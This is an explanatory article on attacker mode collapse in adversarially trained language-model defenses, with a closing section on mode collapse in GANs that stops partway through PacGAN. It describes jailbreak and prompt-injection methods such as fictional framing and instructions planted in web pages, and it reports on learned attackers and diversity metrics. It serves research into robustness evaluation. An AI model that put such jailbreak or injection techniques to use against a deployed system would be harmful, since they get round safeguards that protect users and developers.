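# Attacker mode collapse and false confidence in adversarially trained defenses

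## Attackers, defenders and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model, the defender, harder to attack. A developer runs an attacker, which is a program or second model that searches for inputs on which the defender fails, and then trains the defender on what the attacker found. Developers also use attackers to test finished models, and take a model to be robust if a good attacker seldom succeeds. Both uses go wrong under attacker mode collapse, in which the attacker settles on a few kinds of exploit and neglects others that would have worked. The defender gets better at stopping those few and the attacker's measured success rate falls, but the defender remains vulnerable to the rest.

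In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained two language models against each other, one as attacker and one as defender. They tested the defender on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests assembled as a common test by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024). The share of requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 18.8% before training to 4.7% after it. However, 24% of the prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, still worked, so the HarmBench result alone would have overstated the training's success. A defender trained with a rival method had the same 4.7% on HarmBench but only 10.3% on DAN, less than half the first defender's rate.

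Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of what their trained attackers wrote. The attackers almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or a crime novel, and the researchers think this narrowness may explain the weak result on DAN. They may be right, but the samples came from other runs, in which the attacker trained alone against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so they don't directly show how narrow the attacker was in the run that produced this defender. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a loop in which a collapsed attacker trains a narrow defender, the defender pushes the attacker back into the same kinds of attack, and the pair settles into a state where the defender looks safer than it is.

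### Attacks and threat models

The oldest kind of attack in this literature is the adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines this as an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction to something the attacker chose. The usual illustration is a photograph that a classifier mislabels after alterations too slight for a person to see.

Language models brought two more kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, briefly defines both. A jailbreak tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as role-play. A prompt injection plants instructions that conflict with what the developer or the user wants. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions. In an indirect injection, they are in a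 web page, email or file that the model reads during another task, and the user may never see them.

A threat model defines a fair attack by stating what the attacker may change, know and query. For images, it is often a single number, the maximum change allowed to any pixel. A language model that uses tools needs a longer description. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter one tool response, or a set of unprivileged files, in the defender's working session. The attacker typically sees the latest user message and the original text it is about to replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. An attack that breaks these rules earns no reward. Any claim of robustness holds only relative to a threat model, so a defender that withstands edits to a search result may still fail when the attacker edits something else.

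### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs that the defender may encounter. The defender's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the defender's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that does the most harm to each input's result, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the average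 harm from those changes low. For prompts, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of texts the attacker may submit, and a judge's score of the reply replaces the loss.

The formula is attractive because a solution comes with a guarantee. If the worst allowed change does almost no damage, no allowed attack works, including those nobody has thought of.

Nobody can compute that inner maximum for a large network, however. Training uses some particular attacker, which returns some particular change $a(x)$, and since $a(x)$ is only one member of $\mathcal{S}$,

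$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(x+a(x),\, y;\, \theta)\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

Developers can measure and reduce the left side, but the guarantee concerns the right side. Training may shrink the left side by removing the defender's weaknesses or by moving them to where this attacker does not search, and developers cannot tell which happened from the left side alone.

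Mądry and colleagues knew this and tried to check how large the gap was. Their attacker, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their check has no obvious counterpart for prompts, because the allowed set can include almost any text and two successful attacks may share almost no words.

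### Searching afresh or learning a policy

Projected gradient descent starts a new search for each image. Several attacks on language models also start afresh for each harmful request, searching for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added after the request. Wallace and colleagues note that such searches often need access to the model's internals and many queries, and that the strings they find transfer poorly to other models. A per-input attacker can have a blind spot, but it comes from the search procedure, since success on one input doesn't make the attacker more likely to try the same thing on the next.

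A learned attacker, by contrast, is itself a model, usually a language model. Training gives it a policy, which is a probability distribution over the attacks it might write for a given request. It uses the same parameters for every request, so an update that makes the crime-novel framing more likely for one request tends to make it more likely for the others too. This sharing is useful because the attacker can attack a new request without starting from scratch, but it also means the attacker can collapse on every request at once. Some systems combine the two approaches. The OpenAI attacker, for example, is a trained policy that also tests drafts on the defender and revises them before submitting one.

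### One round of red teaming

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated it with a loop in which one language model writes test questions, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. Without training the attacker for the task, they got offensive replies from a chatbot to 3.7% of half a million questions, or 18,444 in total.

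Later work closes the loop by training on the results. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives enough detail to follow one round with numbers:

1. Generate. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all.
2. Respond. The defender answers every one.
3. Judge. A classifier marks each answer as a success for the attacker (1) or a failure (0).
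4. Update. Training makes the successful attacks more probable and the failed ones less so.

The update compares each attack only with the other 15 for the same request. It subtracts the group's average mark from each attack's mark, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attack's weight. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. This method is called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Bullwinkel and colleagues also used it.

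In each round of Tava's experiment, the attacker goes through these steps twice, writing new attacks the second time. The defender then trains on at most 64 of the successful attacks, each paired with a short refusal as the better answer, and on up to 32 harmless requests for which an ordinary answer is better than a refusal. Without the harmless requests, a defender could do well by refusing everything. A run consists of twelve rounds. In this method, called co-training, each side trains against the other's latest version. The defender learns about attacks only from the attacker's successes, so if most of those share one framing, it learns mostly about that framing.

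*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up to Tava's experiment, lists six places in the loop where the narrowing might start: the defender's adaptation, the judge's scoring, the weights given to attacks, the choice of which attacks to train on, the attacker's update, and the diversity measure itself.

### Reward and the KL penalty

Step 4 is an instance of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each (the reward), and changes so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write down the usual goal for an attacker, which in slightly shortened notation is

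$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]\ -\ \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

$R$ is the reward, a score of how harmful the defender's reply was. $\pi$ is the attacker's policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the language model the attacker started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over texts the attacker writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all texts, and it grows as the attacker favors texts that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

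The reward term alone gives the policy no incentive to vary its outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best output, or on the few outputs that tie for best. This would be true even with better exploration and a perfect reward. The KL penalty discourages this collapse because a policy that always writes the same sentence is very far from any ordinary language model.

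Perez and colleagues added the penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto one high-reward output, and they tried several strengths. With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". These questions were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

A strong penalty keeps the attacker varied but, to the same extent, keeps it weak. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain this in *PISmith* by splitting the divergence into two parts. One part rewards the attacker for randomness in what it writes. The other ties it to the starting model, a general-purpose model that does not produce effective attacks. Tava used a $\beta$ of 0.005 and Bullwinkel and colleagues used 0.1 for the attacker (the two training losses differ, so the values are not strictly comparable), and both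 experiments ended with a less diverse attacker.

### Counting successes

The resulting figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which has at least two meanings. Per attempt, it is the share of all attacks that succeed. Per goal, it is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds.

Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts at each of ten requests, and 16 of the 80 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 20%. The rate per goal, meaning the share of requests with at least one success, is also 20% if the successes are all the attempts at two requests, but 80% if they are spread evenly over eight. The two rates also differed in Tava's first run. Before training, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 4% of 26 test requests, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 15%. After training, the figures were 73% and 100%, in both cases against the original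 defender rather than the co-trained one.

The success rate per goal also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own test, they sent one model a set of supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a highly random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Because replies vary, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times and giving it its own success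 rate.

The judge's errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge scores both with 80% accuracy. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the expected measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

Even with a perfect judge and an agreed number of tries, neither rate measures how the attacks worked. An attacker with one trick that succeeds on every request has an ASR of 100% by both measures, and so does an attacker with twenty such tricks. Once the defender learns to refuse the one trick, the first attacker's rates drop to zero, whether or not the second attacker's other nineteen tricks still work.

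## What counts as attacker mode collapse and how it is measured

Attacker mode collapse occurs when an attacker concentrates on a few exploit families and neglects others that would have succeeded. An exploit family is a set of attacks that use the same strategy, whatever their wording. Researchers mostly measure concentration, because they can compute it from the attacks alone. Checking for neglect requires writing the missing attacks and running them against the defender.

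### Entropy over strategy cells

Yu and colleagues define collapse with a grid. They sort attacks into a finite set of cells $\mathcal{B}$, each standing for one strategy, and let $p_b$ be the share of the attacker's output that falls in cell $b$. The Shannon entropy of these shares is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}} p_b\ln p_b.$$

It is zero if every attack falls in one cell, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln|\mathcal{B}|$, if the attacks spread evenly over all the cells. The attacker has collapsed at a given step of training if

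$$\frac{H(p)}{\ln|\mathcal{B}|}<\tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, with most of its attacks in a few cells that each hold far more than an even share. Yu and colleagues give $\tau$ no value, so their definition can rank attackers but does not fix the point at which collapse begins.

Suppose the grid has eight cells and three attackers each write 100 attacks:

| Attacks per cell | Coverage | Entropy divided by its maximum | Gini–Simpson index |
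|---|---|---|---|
| 86 in one cell, 2 in each of the other seven | 100% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 50 in each of two cells | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25 in each of four cells | 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the dominant cell contributes $-0.86\ln 0.86\approx 0.13$ to the entropy and the other seven contribute $-7\times 0.02\ln 0.02\approx 0.55$. The total is 0.68, and dividing it by $\ln 8\approx 2.08$ gives 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two attackers count as collapsed and the third does not.

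Coverage is the share of cells with at least one attack. It ranks the first attacker highest, even though 86% of that attacker's output is of one kind, because a cell with two attacks counts as much as a cell with 86. Entropy avoids this error but gives the first two attackers the same score. The Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two attacks drawn at random fall in different cells, separates them. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Google system that searches AI agents for weaknesses to prompt injection, reports both entropy and the Gini–Simpson index because entropy responds strongly to rare kinds of attack, while the index depends mainly on the common ones.

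Coverage and entropy also disagree when Yu and colleagues compare their attacker with one from MAGIC, an earlier co-training method. Over the last 15 training steps, their attacker reached 88% of 120 cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, which they take as a sign that MAGIC's attacker had collapsed. But the two attackers were almost equally diverse by entropy, the quantity in Yu and colleagues' own definition. The attackers' entropies were 3.457 and 3.382 out of a possible 4.787, or 0.72 and 0.71 when divided by that maximum.

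The coverage gap may also be somewhat too large. A classifier assigned MAGIC's attacks to cells afterwards, and an attack that matched no cell did not count. This rule seems more likely to overstate Yu and colleagues' lead than to understate it, because an attacker that never trained on the grid probably writes more attacks that fit none of the cells. Yu and colleagues think the rule understates their lead.

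Their clearest case of collapse is a run without their method's diversity reward. It ended with an entropy of 2.49, or 0.52 of the maximum, and successful attacks in 35% of the cells. The full method ended at 0.90 of the maximum, with successful attacks in every cell. These figures come from an archive of successful attacks, whereas the definition of collapse concerns everything the attacker writes.

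### What the cells describe

Yu and colleagues' grid crosses 12 risk categories, such as privacy or elections, with 10 attack styles, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. The risk category describes the subject of an attack, not how it works, and depends largely on which harmful request the attacker received. An attacker that used a single style for every request, evenly over the 12 categories, would have an entropy of $\ln 12\approx 2.48$. That is 0.52 of the maximum, so this attacker would pass even a threshold of 0.5. The run without the diversity reward had nearly the same entropy, although it must have used at least four styles to fill as many cells as it did.

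The labels also need checking, because the attacker labels its own attacks by cell during training and earns a larger reward for naming a neglected cell, so training could reward mislabeling. Yu and colleagues used a separate classifier to relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The two labels matched in 94% to 96% of cases, and the mismatched attacks had earned no more diversity reward than the others.

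He and colleagues describe each successful attack in several ways, including the method that disguises the injected instruction and the harmful consequence. They ran their system with four language models as the attacker. For methods, all four had normalized entropies between 0.765 and 0.794. For consequences, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 0.593 and the others between 0.770 and 0.903. He and colleagues call Gemini's low score on consequences mode collapse, and an evaluation that recorded only methods would have missed it.

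The score also depends on the number of cells. Dividing entropy by its maximum only partly makes grids of different sizes comparable. An attacker that splits its output evenly between two cells scores 0.33 on a grid of eight cells and 0.14 on a grid of 120. Adding cells that no attacker uses lowers every nonzero score, even if the attacks stay the same.

### Distance between attacks

Attack diversity retention (ADR), the measure that Tava introduced, needs no list of strategies. A sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, maps each attack to a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie in similar directions. The cosine distance between two attacks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way. For each harmful request, or behavior, $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the mean distance over all pairs of attacks that the attacker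 writes for it after $u$ updates. Then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

ADR is measured relative to the untrained attacker, whose ADR is therefore 1. A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has gone. Tava's eight attacks per behavior give up to 28 pairs. Over three runs of 24 updates, the mean distance fell from 0.22–0.24 to about 0.14, and ADR ended at 0.60–0.64. The decline was uneven, and in one run ADR rose to 1.66 after the second update before it fell.

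Tava set the threshold for a loss of diversity at 0.75 before training began, and acknowledges that this number is a convention. ADR measures diversity relative to the attacker's starting point, so an attacker with an ADR of 1 may have been narrow from the start. Of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, 13 came from one family of attacks, which asks for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list.

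ADR and entropy can diverge because ADR compares attacks on the same request, while entropy pools attacks on all requests. An attacker that used only one trick on each request, but a different trick for each, would have low ADR and high entropy. Whether that is a problem depends on whether each trick would also have worked on the other requests.

*PLAGUE* (2025), a framework for multi-turn attacks, instead averages the distance only between successful attacks on the same target, skipping targets with fewer than two successes. Counting only successful attacks tends to lower the average. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the mean distance among successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 times the distance among all valid attacks on the same behaviors.

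### Rewording that keeps the strategy

The measures that need the least compute compare words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which gives its red-teaming prompts different personas, scores diversity as one minus Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures overlap between texts in the same set, and the paper computes it on single words. Prompts that repeat few of each other's words get a high diversity score.

An attacker can raise this score without changing its strategy, for example by keeping the same fictional framing and changing the characters, setting and vocabulary each time. The definition of collapse counts these rewordings as one family because they share a strategy. A practical test is whether a defender trained on one version also resists another. If it does, training on the second version adds little. If it doesn't, the defender has learned only the wording of the first, and the rewordings are useful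 training data even though they add no new strategy.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem outside security, in systems where one language model writes reasoning questions and another learns to solve them. Training penalized the question-writing model for wording that overlapped with other questions in the same batch. The penalty fell as training went on, but the questions increasingly required the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. The paper calls this a surface diversity illusion.

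They also describe a local diversity illusion, in which the questions within each batch differ but the writer repeats types from earlier rounds. A researcher who measures an attacker's diversity one batch at a time could miss the same kind of repetition. Pooling attacks from many rounds creates the opposite risk, because an attacker that uses only one strategy per round but changes it between rounds will look diverse.

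Li and colleagues compare the reasoning that questions require by having a model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then measuring the distance between programs. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent of that program. Sentence embeddings are the usual substitute, and they reflect meaning as well as wording, but two stories with different plots can have distant embeddings even if they disguise the request in the same way. Yu and colleagues' attacker and MAGIC's had average sentence similarities of 0.326 and 0.331 and Self-BLEU scores of 0.434 and 0.500, but their coverage differed by a factor of nearly two.

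Counting near-duplicates can understate mode collapse. Tava treated attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates, and their share rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%. Most attacks stayed below the cutoff even as the overall spread shrank by more than a third. Paraphrases of a single template can also stay below it.

### Where the readings disagree

In one of Tava's runs, the mix of families became more even while the attacks within each family became more alike. The follow-up study measures concentration as the sum of the squared family shares, which is one minus the Gini–Simpson index. This sum fell from 0.400 to 0.277, equivalent to a change from 2.5 equally common families to 3.6. Meanwhile, the mean distance between attacks of the same family on the same behavior fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

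Both readings can be right, because the attacker spread its output over more of the listed families but carried out each one more uniformly. It had not collapsed when measured by family, but the list had only seven broad descriptions and a category for everything else. It might have counted as collapsed under a finer list that divided fictional framing into its different forms. The two readings are also not fully independent, because the same encoder produced the distances and assigned each attack to the nearest description. An attack that combined two techniques still got one label.

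Tava's data also includes the reverse case, in which two runs ended with almost the same ADR, 0.64 and 0.62. Hypothetical framing (such as presenting a request as fiction or a thought experiment) made up 79% of the successes in one and 32% in the other. Judged by ADR alone, the two attackers would have looked equally narrow.

The follow-up's measure of wording gave a third result. This measure was the share of distinct three-word sequences that two attacks on the same behavior did not have in common. It started at 0.95 and barely changed in any of the experiment's three arms. Yet in the co-trained arm, the share of attacks that began with the same four words grew from at most 16% around a quarter of the way through training to more than 80% at the end.

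Both can happen because two attacks that open with the same words can still be almost the maximum distance apart. Two 50-word attacks contain 48 three-word sequences each. If they share only their first four words, they have two sequences in common out of 94 distinct ones, and their distance is 0.98. A measure that starts so close to its maximum of 1 cannot register much of a difference, so a flat result is not evidence that the strategies stayed varied.

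Length distorts ADR in the other direction. Even before training, Tava found that pairs of long attacks lay closer together than pairs of short ones, with mean distances of about 0.20 and 0.25. Attacks grew longer during training, so ADR would have fallen somewhat even if the attacker had kept all its strategies. The follow-up corrected for this by comparing attacks within bands of similar length:

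| Arm after 24 updates | ADR | ADR after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Defender that never trained | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Co-trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Length therefore explains part of the fall, but how much is uncertain. Most of the late pairs were in the longest band, so the shorter bands had few comparisons. When the same final attackers wrote a new set of attacks, the correction for the first arm shrank from 0.13 to 0.02. The study also used only one encoder and ran each arm once.

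Correcting for length matters most to anyone who uses a fixed threshold. In Tava's first experiment, all three runs met the 0.75 criterion at the last check, with 95% confidence intervals wholly below it. After correction, the estimates were between 0.68 and 0.72, but every interval extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion. The intervals stayed below 1, so diversity had still fallen.

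### Conditions that resemble collapse

An attacker can produce varied attacks that rarely succeed. Tava's untrained attackers had an ADR of 1 by construction, but their first attempts succeeded on at most 4% of the behaviors. An attacker that wrote random text in every cell of a grid would have maximum entropy and find no successful attacks. Tava therefore counted a fall in ADR as a loss of diversity only if the attacker still worked. Among other requirements, its first-attempt success rate had to be at least ten percentage points above the untrained attacker's, and no more than 5% of its attacks could be invalid. One run failed the success-rate test at an early check because its rate had risen by only four points.

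An attacker can also be both narrow and weak. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, which He and colleagues found to produce a narrow range of consequences, succeeded in 26.5% of its tests on one benchmark, about half the rate of the larger Gemini-3.7-Flash. It may have neglected some consequences because it couldn't bring them about. But on a second benchmark it succeeded more often than the larger model, 42.3% against 37.8%, so weakness explains the narrowness only partly, if at all.

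Researchers also use "entropy collapse" for a different quantity, the policy's uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word). Either token entropy or strategy entropy can be high while the other is low. An attacker that picks at random among eight memorized attacks of 50 tokens, one from each of eight cells, has the maximum strategy entropy. Its token entropy averages only $\ln 8/50\approx 0.04$, because nearly every token is certain once the attack has begun. An attacker that endlessly paraphrases one trick has high token entropy but zero strategy entropy.

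Methods that keep the next token uncertain therefore do not necessarily keep attack strategies varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent techniques for countering entropy collapse in GRPO, the training method that they and Tava used, but neither solved the loss of attack diversity.

In defender forgetting, the defender changes so that it is again vulnerable to attacks it once resisted. This can happen even when the attacker's attacks remain diverse.

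### When concentration is justified

Entropy alone can't show whether an attacker has collapsed, because that also depends on which other attacks would work. Suppose one attack beats every defense the developer can train and no other attack works. An attacker that writes only this attack has zero entropy on any grid, but it hasn't collapsed, and it creates no false confidence because its measured success rate stays high. Now suppose four other families of attack would each succeed half the time. The attacker's output and entropy are the same, but it has now collapsed, and if the developer ever finds a fix for the one attack, the evaluation will miss the other four families.

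To tell these cases apart, let $q_b$ be the success rate that a competent attack from cell $b$ would have against the current defender. Collapse requires cells where $p_b$ is close to zero and $q_b$ is not. Entropy, coverage, ADR and Self-BLEU do not measure $q_b$, so they cannot establish collapse without further tests.

The neglected attacks often work, though less well than the common ones. In Tava's follow-up, 80% to 92% of late-training attacks in the co-trained and frozen-defender arms began with their iteration's most common four words. These attacks succeeded 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 47% to 52% for attacks with other openings. Optimizing only for success therefore favors the common opening, but this hurts the defender's training because the defender sees few examples of the other attacks, which still beat it about half the time.

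That is fairly good evidence that the concentration went further than the defender's weaknesses justified, although attacks with different openings can use the same strategy. The figures also cover only attacks that the attacker still wrote. A family it had abandoned has no success rate to compare, and a clumsy attack from that family could fail even though a skilled one would succeed.

Collapse therefore depends on how the researcher divides attacks into strategies and on which of the neglected attacks would have worked. The second condition makes collapse easier to show than to rule out. Under a given division, one working attack from a neglected family is enough to show it. A finding of no collapse can be overturned by a finer division or by a better attack from a family the attacker neglected.

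## Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

Mode collapse was a known problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs) years before anyone trained language models to attack each other. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other so that one learns to produce realistic data, usually images. A mode is a distinct kind of example in the data, such as the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits, and a collapsed GAN produces only a few of the modes. Much of the explanation for this also applies to attackers, but most of the remedies don't apply directly.

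### The generator and the discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real example or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. They train on the objective

$$\min_G\max_D\ V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

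The discriminator raises $V$ by giving high probabilities to real examples and low ones to generated examples. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that the discriminator rates as real.

If $p_g$ is the distribution of the generator's output, the best discriminator against it is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this into the objective and found that $V$ becomes $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. If the discriminator is always optimal for the current generator, the generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution, with every mode in its correct proportion. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere because real and generated samples have the same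 distribution.

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof assumes networks that can represent any function and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each generator update, but real training alternates small updates of the two networks. They warned that if the generator trains too much between discriminator updates, it may turn many different noise values into the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

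### Why the generator collapses

Goodfellow's later tutorial, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), explains the collapse by the order in which the minimum and maximum are taken. In the order above, $\min_G\max_D$, the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is optimized against it, so the discriminator can exploit any difference between the generated and real data. In the reverse order, $\max_D\min_G$, the discriminator is fixed first. The generator's term is then an average of $\log(1-D(x))$ over its outputs. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the generator minimizes it by putting all its output at the single point where $D$ is highest.

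Gradient training doesn't clearly follow either order. Each network takes a small step against the current version of the other, and according to the tutorial, the result often resembles the reverse order. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward a single point.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) gives a more mechanical account of collapse. The discriminator judges each sample separately, so its gradients never push the generator's outputs apart. Shortly before a collapse, the gradients push many similar samples in similar directions, and all the outputs move toward the point the discriminator currently rates most realistic. Once the outputs are identical, they get identical gradients, so gradient descent can no longer separate them. The discriminator then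 learns to reject that point, and the outputs move together to another.

### A ring of eight clusters

Metz and colleagues demonstrated this on data from eight Gaussian clusters evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.02, and neighboring centers are about 1.5 apart, so almost no data lies between clusters.

Suppose the generator reproduces cluster 1 perfectly and ignores the other seven. Cluster 1 contains an eighth of the real data, so the best discriminator outputs $\frac{1/8}{1/8+1}=\frac19$ there and 1 at the other clusters. The generator now gains by leaving cluster 1. Putting all its output on one of the other seven clusters would score as well as spreading it over all of them, and a trained discriminator will rate one of them slightly above the rest. If that is cluster 2 and the generator moves there, the discriminator's output falls to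 1/9 at cluster 2 and goes back up to 1 at cluster 1, so the generator can return to cluster 1.

The objective itself is not at fault. If the generator divides its output evenly among some of the clusters and the discriminator responds perfectly each time, $V$ falls as coverage grows:

| Clusters covered | Discriminator's answer at those clusters | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.63 |
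| 4 | 0.33 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

A generator that took the discriminator's response into account would therefore spread its samples across the clusters. In Metz and colleagues' experiment, the standard generator moved around the ring of clusters and never put significant probability on more than one at a time.

Complete collapse like this is rare, according to the tutorial, but partial collapse is common, for example when many images share a color scheme or show the same dog from several angles. *PacGAN* (Lin et al., 2017) reports that a different standard GAN, trained on a similar ring, covered an average of 6.3 of the eight clusters over ten runs.

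### Unrolling the discriminator

Metz and colleagues' remedy is to score the generator against the discriminator's future response. If $f$ is the objective and $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the two networks' parameters, the generator minimizes

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D)=f\big(\theta_G,\ \theta_D^K(\theta_G,\theta_D)\big),$$

where $\theta_D^K$ is the discriminator after $K$ simulated updates against the current generator. The gradient passes back through all $K$ updates, so it includes the effect of the generator's change on the discriminator. On the ring, moving all the output to cluster 2 no longer pays, because the simulated discriminator already rejects cluster 2. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

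A larger test used stacked MNIST, a dataset in which each image combines three handwritten digits, one per color channel, for 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the standard GAN produced 31 combinations on average and the GAN with ten simulated updates produced 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the standard GAN produced 628 and the GAN with ten simulated updates produced 817, but a single simulated update gave only 524. Metz and colleagues deliberately chose small networks because reasonably large ones covered all 1,000 combinations without any remedy. Their results therefore show that unrolling helps a weak discriminator, but they don't show that GANs usually lose most of their modes. Unrolling also increases the computation per training step in proportion to $K$.

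Metz and colleagues also trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with zero (the standard GAN), one, five or ten simulated updates. The samples from all four versions looked about equally good. For each version, they then searched for the noise input that came closest to reproducing each of a set of real training photographs. The standard GAN gave the best match for only 0.63% of the photographs, and the ten-update version for 61%. The average errors were closer, at 0.023 for the standard GAN and 0.018 for the ten-update version. The standard GAN's matches were therefore usually only modestly worse, but looking at its samples could not have revealed what it was unable to produce.

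### Judging samples in groups

Salimans and colleagues changed what the discriminator sees. In minibatch discrimination, it compares each sample with the others in the same training batch. Learned weights turn the features of sample $i$ into a matrix with rows $M_{i,b}$, and the discriminator receives, for each row,

$$o(x_i)_b=\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\rVert_1\big).$$

This sum is large when many samples in the batch are close to sample $i$. If generated batches contain more near-copies than real batches, the discriminator can use closeness as evidence that a sample is fake, and the generator can lower its loss by moving its outputs apart.

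The method's effect varies with the setting. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it raised coverage of a 25-cluster grid from 17.3 clusters to 23.8, but lowered coverage of the ring from 6.3 clusters to 4.3, with the same architecture. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) replaced it with a simpler signal, the standard deviation of each feature across the batch, given to the discriminator as one extra input.

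PacGAN, Lin and colleagues' own method, gives the discriminator $m$ samples at once, all real or all generated, and asks for a single verdict on the group. They illustrate its effect with real data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two flawed generators. One never produces anything below 0.2 and is even above it. The other covers the whole range but produces too little in the lower half, with a density of 0.6 there and 1.4 in the upper half. A discriminator that sees one sample at a time can't rank them, because both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. (This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.)

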